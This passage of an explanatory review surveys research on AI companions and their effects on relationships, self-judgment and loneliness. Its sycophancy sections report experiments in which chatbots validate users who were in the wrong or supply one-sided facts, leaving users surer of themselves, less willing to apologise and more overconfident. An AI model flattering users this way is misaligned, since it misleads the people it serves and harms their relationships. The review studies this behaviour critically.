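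The participants had also chosen their relationships, as the researchers point out, and people who find chatbots unsatisfying don't stay with one for months. Of the 50 chatbot users, 27 wanted to extend the relationship into the physical world, for example by giving the chatbot a robot body. They were satisfied with the relationship, but it evidently lacked something that human partners provide. People who already have a human partner may therefore find a companion more attractive as a supplement than as a replacement.

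Romantic relationships with virtual characters have been linked to both weaker and stronger intentions to marry. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a Chinese survey by Jia-Lin Zhao and colleagues of 503 people who had had such a relationship in the past year. Those who found the relationship emotionally fulfilling and authentic were less inclined to marry a real person, and the link with emotional fulfilment was stronger among men. But those who felt happy and competent with the character had more positive attitudes to marriage and more confidence that they could achieve it, which went with a greater intention to marry. Zhao's team had expected immersion in the game to weaken people's attachment to social norms about marriage, but the more immersed players endorsed those norms more.

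If these opposing influences are real, they could cancel out on average. The survey is limited evidence about AI companions, though. Many participants played romantic video games, where characters follow a storyline, and the researchers recruited by asking players to pass the survey on. They also measured intentions, and people who don't want to marry may simply get more out of virtual romance.

### Which came first?

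People with AI companions have less stable relationships. This may be because the companion damages the relationship, because people in troubled relationships seek companions, or because something else causes both.

An AI companion could harm a relationship by raising expectations, as the experiments on friends and family tentatively suggest. It could also make single life more appealing, replace difficult conversations, or hurt a partner who finds out about it. But the survey found no sign that heavy users are less satisfied overall, so if companions do harm, it is probably not mainly by making people unhappy with their partners.

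The same result counts against the idea that unhappiness drives people to AI companions. The idea is more plausible if they are missing something specific. A woman may love her husband and enjoy their sex life but talk to an AI because he changes the subject whenever she is upset. She would then report poor communication and heavy use, as people did in the survey, even if the AI had changed nothing.

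Several other factors could produce both companion use and instability. People who like novelty may both flirt with chatbots and think more about leaving their partners. Depression can strain a relationship, and in the earlier American survey, people who had chatted with a romantic AI scored slightly higher on depression. Careless answering could also contribute, since people who tick boxes at random will look like heavy users with unstable relationships more often than careful participants do.

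The explanations may also reinforce one another. A couple quarrels, one of them confides in a chatbot, they talk less, and the next quarrel is worse. Still, they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Over time | If researchers assign companions at random |
|---|---|---|
| Companions damage relationships | Use increases, then the relationship gets worse | Couples with a companion do worse |
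| Troubled partners seek companions | The relationship gets worse, then use increases | No difference |
| A lasting trait causes both | Users have worse relationships throughout, but a change in one doesn't lead to a change in the other | No difference |

### A study that could separate them

A good study would begin with couples in which neither person has used an AI companion, and question both partners every month for at least a year. Researchers could then check whether a person's use rises before or after the relationship deteriorates. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers would remove the influence of traits that don't change, such as a taste for novelty. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a similar study of loneliness that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. The apparent direction of the link depended on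 which measure of loneliness was used, so researchers studying couples should choose their main measures in advance.

The partner's answers would be as important as the user's. If a companion helps someone feel calm by avoiding problems, the user may report a happy relationship while the partner reports a distant one. If the user learns to communicate better, the partner should notice. Researchers could also film each couple discussing a disagreement at the start and end of the year, and have people who don't know about the companion rate how well the couple listen to each other. Recruitment is harder when users keep the companion secret, because a study advertised as being about AI companions would alert their partners. Researchers could instead ask everyone privately about many kinds of apps.

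Even with monthly surveys, researchers could mistake the effect of a new baby or a lost job for the effect of a companion. To rule this out, they could recruit couples in which one person wants to try a companion, then randomly choose who starts immediately and who waits six months. They would need about 400 couples in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A third group could use a companion that is just as warm but encourages users to raise complaints with their partner. If only the ordinary companion made relationships worse, avoiding difficult conversations would be a likely cause. But both partners would have to consent to the trial, so it couldn't measure the damage done by keeping a companion secret.

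## Does an agreeable AI change how users judge themselves?

An AI companion could lower or raise its users' opinions of themselves. A woman who admires her chatbot's patience may feel impatient by comparison (a contrast effect). But if the chatbot also tells her every evening that she is thoughtful and was right to be angry, she may come to believe it. The two effects could cancel out, so a study that finds no change in self-esteem does not rule them out.

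Feeling good about oneself is also different from judging oneself accurately. If the angry message to Dana was unfair, a chatbot that calls it self-respect makes the woman feel better but judge herself less accurately. If she is depressed and blames herself for every quarrel, the same praise might make her judgement more accurate. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they can check her opinion of herself against something else, such as a test score or the judgement of people who weren't involved.

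### Being told you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what happens when a chatbot takes someone's side in a quarrel. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, other users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, eleven language models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases.

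The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with Reddit users that it was wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. All participants rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

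| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

These are large differences for a single conversation. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though apologizing in an experiment is easier than apologizing in person.

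The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore have arisen because criticism made people less sure of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot in their study of conflicts, and people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that criticism accounts for a good part of the gap.

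The right comparison depends on what the user would have done without the chatbot. If the woman would have told a frank friend about Dana, the friend might have talked her into apologizing, and she misses that correction by talking to an approving chatbot instead. If she would have told nobody, the neutral comparison is the better guide, and the chatbot may leave her about as sure of herself as before.

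Only the imagined conflicts give much evidence of how accurately participants judged themselves. Reddit users, who may not be the best judges, had already decided that the writer was wrong, so participants who felt more in the right were further from the consensus. In the real conflicts, no outsider knew who was right. In an earlier version of the article with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, where people's opinions could change. Some of the people who became surer of themselves were probably right.

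The second experiment tested whether people discount praise from a machine. All participants read replies written by AI, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written theirs. Participants trusted the reply more if they thought it came from a person, yet approval affected their sense of being right by about the same amount either way. Users who put AI in a separate category might not compare their friends with it, but its approval still seems to affect them. The effect was stronger among people who considered their adviser objective, and many participants described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

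### Does agreement inflate people's opinion of themselves?

Someone can be too sure that she was right about one thing without thinking she is kinder or cleverer than other people. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured both people's confidence in particular opinions and how they saw themselves compared with others.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, a second with a version instructed to question them, and a third with a version given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion,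 immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, also used Claude and Gemini.

The effects on political opinions were small. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

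People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves more favourably against the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though they had been discussing politics and not their own character. Perhaps the chatbot's agreement about gun control felt to them like evidence that they were sensible.

The experiments did not measure how intelligent or empathic participants were. But the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should be similar in these traits, and if one group rates itself higher than another, at least one must be misjudging itself. People already tend to rate themselves above average on desirable traits, so the higher rating is probably less accurate.

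This increase may not last. In the three-week trial of personal advice, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher, compared with the average person, than users of the neutral chatbot did. People may feel clever just after a pleasant conversation but not the next day, or they may start to discount praise they get every time. The comparisons also differed, since the trial's neutral chatbot discussed the same personal problems, while Rathje's control group talked about pets.

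### How true facts can make someone overconfident

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated a sycophantic chatbot's validation of the user from the facts it supplies to support the user's side. Among chatbots that gave facts, the sycophantic one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one, but there was no such difference among chatbots that gave no facts. Validation made people enjoy the conversation more, but it was the one-sided facts that changed their opinions.

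*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically why such facts can mislead even someone who reasons well. When a rational person learns a new fact, she should update her beliefs like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the fact if she is right ÷ chance of the fact if she is wrong)

Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that Dana has stopped caring about her or that Dana is having a bad month, so the odds are 1 to 1. The chatbot reminds her of three things she has mentioned before: Dana forgot her birthday, took two days to answer a message and left a party early. If each is twice as likely when Dana has stopped caring as when she is having a bad month, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, and the woman is 89% sure that Dana has stopped caring. The three facts are true and her arithmetic is correct, but she mistakenly treats the facts as a fair sample.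 The chatbot picked ones that fit her suspicion and left out the time Dana drove her to hospital, so she would have reached 89% whatever Dana felt.

The same paper reports an experiment in which people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers, a task with a right answer. Over three rounds with an ordinary GPT model, 105 participants became 5.4 points more confident (d = 0.24). They were worse at finding the rule than people who saw random sequences, because some of the random sequences fitted the true rule but contradicted what people expected. The rise in confidence is weaker evidence because it was measured within one group, and people might become more confident with practice regardless of who helps them.

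Human Progress reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which 1,500 participants made choices in 30 situations drawn from economics and the social sciences. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them and gave them more arguments for their own side than for the other. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not expected this result. Perhaps the arguments for the other side included some that people had not thought of. The experiment measured what people chose, not what they thought of themselves, but it shows that a flattering manner alone is not enough to predict overconfidence.

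### Do people compare themselves with AI?

The best evidence on whether people compare themselves with AI comes from experiments on creative work. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) showed two groups the same joke, drawing, poem, story or cartoon caption. They told one group that an AI had produced it and the other that it came from another person taking surveys online.

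People who believed an AI had made the work were more confident that they could do better than people who believed a human had made it. The effect ranged from d = 0.24 to d = 0.67 across the experiments, each with about 400 or 800 participants. It was 0.49 for a poem that was really by Robert Frost. People also thought the AI was less talented than the human, which would explain their confidence. When the text was a factual paragraph about rain, they thought the AI and the human were about equally capable, and the supposed author made no difference to their confidence.

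One experiment checked whether this confidence was justified. After seeing a caption for a cartoon, 401 people wrote their own. Those who thought an AI had written the first caption rated their own as funnier (3.52 out of 7) than the other participants rated theirs (3.16). Three raters who didn't know which group each writer belonged to found no difference between the groups' captions. The extra confidence might still be useful, because in another experiment 23.5% of people were willing to write a story after reading one they thought was by an AI, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had written it.

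These results suggest that people judge themselves against AI, at least for particular skills, and that the effect depends on how good they think it is. In two further experiments, participants were less confident when the researchers described the AI as emotionally deep or authentic than when they described it as lacking those qualities. Describing a human author in these ways had the same effect. If people considered AI too different to compare themselves with, descriptions of the AI should not have affected their confidence.

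Most of the questions asked whether participants could do better than the joke or poem they had seen, so someone could say yes because she thought less of AI jokes, without thinking any more of herself. The ratings of people's own captions are better evidence that their view of themselves changed. There was also no control group that saw nothing, so a human author may have lowered people's confidence rather than an AI raising it.

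The researchers also collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, and someone impressed by an AI's stories might now feel outclassed by them.

### Could a kind chatbot make its users feel unkind?

If people judge their kindness the way they judge their jokes, a companion's effect will depend on whether they think it is kinder than they are. Most people don't think so at first. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) surveyed 199 employed Americans, who rated humans' capacity for empathy at 6.41 out of 7 and AI's at 2.69. Someone with this opinion has little reason to feel unkind compared with a chatbot, and the comparison may even make them feel kinder.

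That opinion could change with experience. In another of their experiments, 499 people discussed a bad encounter with the same chatbot, but half believed they were talking to a trained person at a support hotline. On a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected", people who knew it was an AI gave it 71.9 on average, while those who thought it was human gave it 65.5. After months of being surprised by her companion's empathy, a user might decide that it is kinder than she is and begin to compare upward. She would probably notice its greater patience much sooner, because it never gets tired. The researchers did not ask participants how kind or patient they considered themselves, so this is a prediction.

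None of these experiments gave participants a companion with a face, so they also can't show how an idealized face affects self-esteem or body image. Experiments with photographs and social media suggest it would cause a small, brief drop in body satisfaction, but a companion might offset this by complimenting its user. Researchers could test both effects by giving people the same chatbot with a beautiful avatar, an ordinary one or none, having half of the chatbots in each group compliment the user's appearance, and measuring body satisfaction before and after several weeks of use. They should also include some people who design their own avatar, because someone who has chosen every feature of a face may not see it as a rival.

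### Five days of chatting or keeping a diary

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) reports an experiment that measured self-esteem directly, though only over five days. Students at a Singapore university spent at least five minutes each evening chatting with ChatGPT as a friend for one working week and writing a journal for another. The researchers randomized the order. Of the 86 students they recruited, 52 completed the study.

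*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports that self-esteem averaged 2.72 out of 4 after journaling and 2.63 after chatting with a friendly chatbot (d = 0.29, p = 0.045). The researchers did not measure self-esteem before the study, so journaling may have raised it while chatting had no effect, although they discuss the difference as a reduction. They suggest that a journal encourages people to reflect on themselves, whereas a conversation moves their attention to the next reply.

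The difference may also be due to chance. Of the ten exploratory outcomes, which included loneliness, anxiety and sleep, only self-esteem differed significantly. If neither activity had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The researchers calculated a Bayes factor of 1.06, which means the data fit a real difference and no difference almost equally well.

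Even if the result is real, it provides little evidence about the effects of comparison or sycophancy. The students did not rate themselves against ChatGPT, and the study did not include a less agreeable chatbot. It also measured only how students felt about themselves, not whether their self-judgments were accurate.

### Does low self-esteem lead people to chatbots?

People may also turn to AI because they already think badly of themselves. Someone who expects criticism from other people has more reason than most to prefer an AI that won't criticize her.

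Raveendhran and Foulk found that people worry less about being judged by an AI. In one experiment, 600 employed Americans imagined arriving late for work and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. After writing about how they felt, they all heard the same supportive message, but half believed it came from a coworker and half from an AI. The AI group was less afraid that the listener thought badly of them (3.00 out of 5, compared with 3.45; d = 0.44) and felt less anxious and stressed. They found a similar difference in a second experiment with 1,099 people, in which the human was a stranger at a support hotline. Both experiments were run in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so participants were reacting mostly to the idea of an AI.

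In a third experiment, which used real conversations, 448 people each described an unpleasant encounter and received one reply, from either GPT-3.5 or another participant. Participants again feared judgement less with the AI (d = 0.43), but negative feelings, anxiety and stress did not differ between the groups. In a mediation analysis, participants who feared judgement less felt better, and the researchers concluded that reduced fear improved well-being. They had not predicted an overall difference, because the quality of the replies varied so much. Something else about the AI's replies may have cancelled the benefit, or people who were calmer to begin with may have worried less about being judged. Average fear was low in both groups, at 1.39 out of 5 with the AI and 1.74 with a person.

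These experiments measured how much people feared a listener would judge them, not their self-esteem or how accurately they judged themselves. Feeling safe could help the woman judge herself more accurately if it let her admit that her message to Dana was cruel, but it would help much less if the chatbot then told her the message wasn't.

The results make it plausible that low self-esteem causes heavy chatbot use. If so, a survey could link low self-esteem to heavy use even if companions raise self-esteem slightly. Researchers could test this by measuring people's self-esteem before they first use a companion and seeing whether it predicts how much they later use it. If they also asked users and their friends to rate the same qualities in the user, they could learn whether users' opinions of themselves become more accurate.

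## Do users become lonelier or spend less time with other people?

Psychologists usually define loneliness as a gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want. An AI companion could narrow this gap by making users feel that they have company. It could also widen the gap by replacing time with friends or by making users want more attention from them.

Lonely people also seek these apps out. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that 19.5% of 14,440 reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of 8,627 reviews of ChatGPT. Experiments are therefore better evidence of the apps' effects than surveys of existing users.

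### Relief after a conversation

In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people online and asked them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to Jessie, a chatbot built on GPT-3, and others talked to the same chatbot but were told it was human. The rest texted another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

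| How people spent 15 minutes | Number analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell significantly in all three groups that had a conversation, by about the same amount with the chatbot (d = 0.25) as with another participant (d = 0.24). It did not change significantly among people who watched YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing.

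These results are weak evidence that a chatbot is as good as a person. The test statistics imply a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference between the two reductions. Each reduction was also about 7 points, so either kind of conversation could have been twice as helpful as the other. About half of the recruits failed a check question, mostly because its wording was confusing. The researchers excluded them, though the results were similar when they were put back. The human partner was a stranger doing a paid online task, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend.

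A May 2024 study better tested what a companion adds by having 1,381 people each talk to one of three chatbots for 15 minutes. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with an assistant that avoided emotional replies. It barely changed with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People felt much more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (70.6 against 24.9 out of 100), and in a mediation analysis this feeling accounted for most of the companion's advantage. All three groups had just used a chatbot, so the novelty of talking to one can't explain the difference.

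De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in which 314 people talked to a GPT-4 version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). After chatting, they were less lonely than 362 people who only answered questions about loneliness once a day.

That comparison favours the chatbot, because one group had just finished a pleasant conversation and the other might have been doing anything. A lasting benefit should appear in the ratings people gave before their next chat. Those averaged 36.6 over the week, while the comparison group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Most of the relief had apparently worn off by the next day. Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, so that decline can't be attributed to the chatbot.

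### After two or three weeks

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether daily conversations reduce loneliness for longer. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left their old friends and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, the students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*).

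Only the students who texted another student were less lonely afterwards. Sam put students in a less negative mood than the journal did, but was no better at reducing loneliness. This fits the results from Jessie, since a chatbot can improve someone's mood for an evening without changing how lonely she feels in general.

However, the trial does not rule out an effect from Sam. With about 100 students per group, a simple comparison would miss an effect smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations more than half the time. If writing a journal helps people a little, comparing Sam with journaling would also understate any benefit from Sam. A fellow student may have offered something most strangers couldn't, because the two could meet in person and become friends. The students who had texted each other were the most likely to continue after the study ended.

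In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 Americans to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a commercial companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or on "social health", a scale that covers satisfaction with friends, family and partners as well as a sense of belonging.

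The only difference was that Replika users had a stronger desire to connect after one week (1.95 out of 5, compared with 1.46) and after two (1.94, compared with 1.49), but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. That would be good if it led users to contact friends, but participants were asked only whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and some Replika users may have wanted these from Replika.

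Most participants also had little desire to keep using their companion. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had used it again, while 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing. Trials like this one measure what happens when fairly typical people are given a companion, so they are less informative about people who seek one out and talk to it for hours.

### Four weeks in France

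The largest trial found that personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. In early 2026, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a large sample of French adults to talk to an AI about personal matters at least once a day for four weeks, using any tool they liked (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026). The other half carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to AI also became less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov (*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026), the trial had 12,365 participants, and the AI group spent less time in person with friends and family.

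These effects could be very small. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) calculated in their plan for *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* that even 8,000 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. An increase of that size would put 52% of the AI group above the other group's average loneliness, instead of 50%. Without the effect sizes, the trial is much stronger evidence that daily conversations increased loneliness than that the increase was large.

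The study compared everyone who was asked to talk to AI with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they followed the instructions. This keeps the groups alike, but it makes the measured effect smaller if many people ignored the request. People in the comparison group could also keep using AI as usual. The effect on someone who began a daily habit was therefore probably larger than the average.

People knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling lonely because they expected AI to be bad for them. But they rated the conversations as pleasant, which we would not expect if they were simply expressing a dislike of AI. Their opinions are also less likely to affect how many dinners they report eating alone in the past week than how lonely they say they feel, although they may misremember the number.

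A more serious problem is that the trial changed two things at once. The AI group talked to a machine and also spent part of every day on their feelings, goals and worries. Fréget and colleagues recognized before the trial that this daily focus on personal matters might encourage rumination, which is going over a problem repeatedly without resolving it. A woman who discusses Dana with an AI every evening for a month may end up lonelier because she has thought about Dana so often, and writing in a diary might have had the same effect. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a third group that wrote about personal matters without AI.

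The researchers also suggested that an AI might reinforce grievances by siding with users in their quarrels, which is a form of sycophancy. They couldn't check how often this happened, because participants chose their own AI tools and the researchers never saw the conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of sycophancy more directly by comparing sycophantic and neutral chatbots, and found that people spent about as much time with others whichever chatbot they used.

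### People who choose to use AI more

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by MIT and OpenAI that asked all 981 participants to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment made a significant difference to loneliness or to how much people socialized. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported small differences between conditions, so the results seem to be sensitive to the method of analysis.

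Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could use it for as long as they liked. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, those who used it for longer were lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use. These associations were small, and although they come from a randomized trial, they are only correlations because the researchers did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT for longer. For example, a participant whose weekend plans were canceled would have had both more time for ChatGPT and more reason to feel lonely.

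On average across all groups, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less over the four weeks. No group went without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. People may have gone out less over that time anyway.

Following people for longer can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed 2,149 people for 12 months. According to 404 Media, the researchers questioned them once a quarter. Loneliness and using chatbots for company predicted each other, but the apparent direction depended on how the researchers measured loneliness.

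If loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other, someone who feels lonely in spring turns to a chatbot and is lonelier by summer than she would otherwise have been. Folk and Dunn suggest that easy but shallow conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. But a survey every three months misses much of what happens in between. If her best friend moves away in April, she may begin talking to a chatbot in May and feel worst in August, once she has stopped expecting visits. Her chatbot use would then predict her later loneliness without contributing to it.

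Researchers at Aalto University in Finland and their colleagues compared Replika users' Reddit posts from before and after they started using the app with posts by similar people who had not used it. Replika users came to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but they also expressed more emotion and wrote more about their relationships with others. The comparison accounts for differences between people that stay the same over time, such as a gloomy way of writing, but not for a crisis that drove someone to Replika. Getting used to confiding in a chatbot may also lead people to write more openly about loneliness they already felt.

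### What does AI replace?

Participants in these experiments spent too little time with chatbots to displace much contact with other people. Ten minutes a day with Replika is an hour and ten minutes a week, which still leaves time for dinner with a friend. But the conversations could replace human contact by removing the reason for it. If a woman has already told a chatbot about her day, she may not ring her sister, and then they won't arrange to eat together on Friday.

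Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that using AI makes people lonelier and leads them to see others less. They installed a browser extension that blocked more than 30 AI services on the computers of 625 ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported. The difference in time spent socializing was not significant over the full two weeks (p = 0.077), but it grew during that time.

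Only about 3% of the conversations these users shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. AI seems to have displaced ordinary requests to other people for help. When the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% said without further prompting that they had turned to other people for things they would have asked an AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Such requests probably lead to more personal conversation too, as when a son calls his mother for a recipe and she asks how he is. About 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. That might also have happened if they had given up almost any other popular app.

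The French trial added personal conversations with AI and found more isolation, while this trial removed AI and found less. Their agreement is encouraging because the two trials have different possible flaws. Rumination may explain the French result, but it can't explain why people who mostly used ChatGPT for work felt less lonely without it.

However, the deactivation trial has its own weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have made an effort to see people as part of the experiment. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn a bonus of $80 and the others less than $6. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the difference in dropout, but the adjustment can't account for every reason people left.

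The lower loneliness lasted at least two weeks after people could use AI again (0.16 standard deviations), possibly because they had revived some friendships. But only 442 of the original 625 answered this final survey, and the two-week group reported still using AI less than the others, so it isn't clear whether the benefit would last if they went back to using AI as much as before.

### Why do the studies disagree?

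The table compares the experiments that lasted at least a week. "Blinding" means keeping people from knowing which treatment they received, so that their expectations can't affect the results. People can't be blinded to whether they are talking to a chatbot, but it helps if every group uses one. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that a study had an 80% chance of finding.

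| Study | Comparison | Dose | AI | Blinding | Smallest detectable effect | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Only rating loneliness | 15 minutes a day for 7 days | Caring GPT-4 companion | None | 0.22 | Lower just after each chat |
| Li and colleagues, in UBC | Journal, or texting a student | Daily for 14 days | Custom supportive chatbot | None | About 0.40 | Lower only after texting a student |
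| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Replika | None, but both groups had a daily task | 0.45 | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Other ways of using ChatGPT | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | ChatGPT | Partial, since everyone used ChatGPT | 0.22 | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Usual habits | At least one conversation a day for 28 days | Any tool the user chose | None | 0.06 | Higher with AI |
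| Zhao and colleagues | One day without AI | 14 days without AI | ChatGPT and other assistants | None | About 0.13 | Lower without AI |

The French figure comes from the researchers' plan, and the deactivation trial's figure comes from the precision of its main result. The others are based on a simple comparison between two groups the size of those in each study. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would make these figures somewhat smaller.

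Much of the disagreement between studies comes from when they measured loneliness. Companions reduced loneliness immediately after a conversation, but not when researchers measured it weeks later. A pleasant conversation, like a good film or a drink, can make someone feel less lonely for a while without having a lasting effect.

The null results are also compatible with the French result. If daily conversations with AI raise loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, Li's trial and the Replika trial would each have had only about a one in ten chance of detecting it. They could also have missed a small benefit, but the French trial makes a general benefit unlikely, at least for people who start having personal conversations because somebody asked them to.

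Some of the remaining differences arise because the studies used different comparison groups. Li's chatbot compared poorly with a fellow student, but it might compare better with an evening alone. Fang's trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show the effect of having one, whatever its sample size. If every version of ChatGPT made people lonelier by the same amount, the trial would find no difference between the versions.

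Some of the differences between the results may be real, because the studies used different products for different purposes. Replika's users could play, flirt or talk about films, while the French participants had to discuss personal matters. The trials also used different models, from GPT-4 in 2024 to whatever the French participants chose in 2026. None of the trials lasted longer than four weeks, but people lose touch with friends over years.

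The trials provide little evidence that a companion makes a typical user less lonely after the conversation ends, and some evidence, mainly from one large trial, that it slightly increases loneliness. The effects on general well-being are less consistent. The French participants became less satisfied with their lives, but Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or psychological well-being, and Kirk and colleagues found little change in well-being in their month-long British trial.

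### Do higher expectations make people lonely?

Loneliness is a gap between the connection people have and the connection they want, so an AI companion could make someone lonelier without reducing her time with friends. If a chatbot raised Maya's comparison level, the standard by which she judges her relationships, she could feel lonely even though she spent as much time with Tom and her friends as before.

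None of these studies measured whether people had come to expect more from others. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) planned to measure satisfaction with partners, family and friends, among other outcomes. They later described the effects of AI as adverse across all categories of outcome, so these ratings probably fell. But lower satisfaction wouldn't show that people expected more. A wife might be less satisfied with her husband because she expects more of him or because they now eat separately, and the trial found that people ate alone more often.

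The social health scale in the Replika trial has the same limitation. It measures how people feel about their friendships and relationships, but not what they think a good friend should do. The desire to connect, which rose for two weeks, is closer to a measure of how much connection people want. But wanting company on a given evening is different from expecting friends to be more attentive, and loneliness did not rise significantly along with the desire to connect.

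The deactivation trial provides weak evidence that the quality of social interactions matters as well as the quantity. People who gave up AI became somewhat more satisfied with their social interactions (0.14 standard deviations), though the effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changes in people's social lives after one week could explain their loneliness at the end of the trial. The estimated indirect effect was 0.054 standard deviations through satisfaction and 0.025 through time spent socializing.

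Lower expectations could produce this result, since friends may have seemed more helpful without a patient and knowledgeable assistant to compare them with. But in the open-ended answers, 8.5% of the two-week group said they felt more present or genuine in conversation, which suggests that the conversations improved. Relationships and personal reflection also made up only a small part of participants' conversations with ChatGPT, so most participants probably had little reason to compare their friends' listening with ChatGPT's. The researchers measured satisfaction before the final level of loneliness, which is consistent with satisfaction reducing loneliness. Still, people who felt less lonely for another reason may have enjoyed company more.

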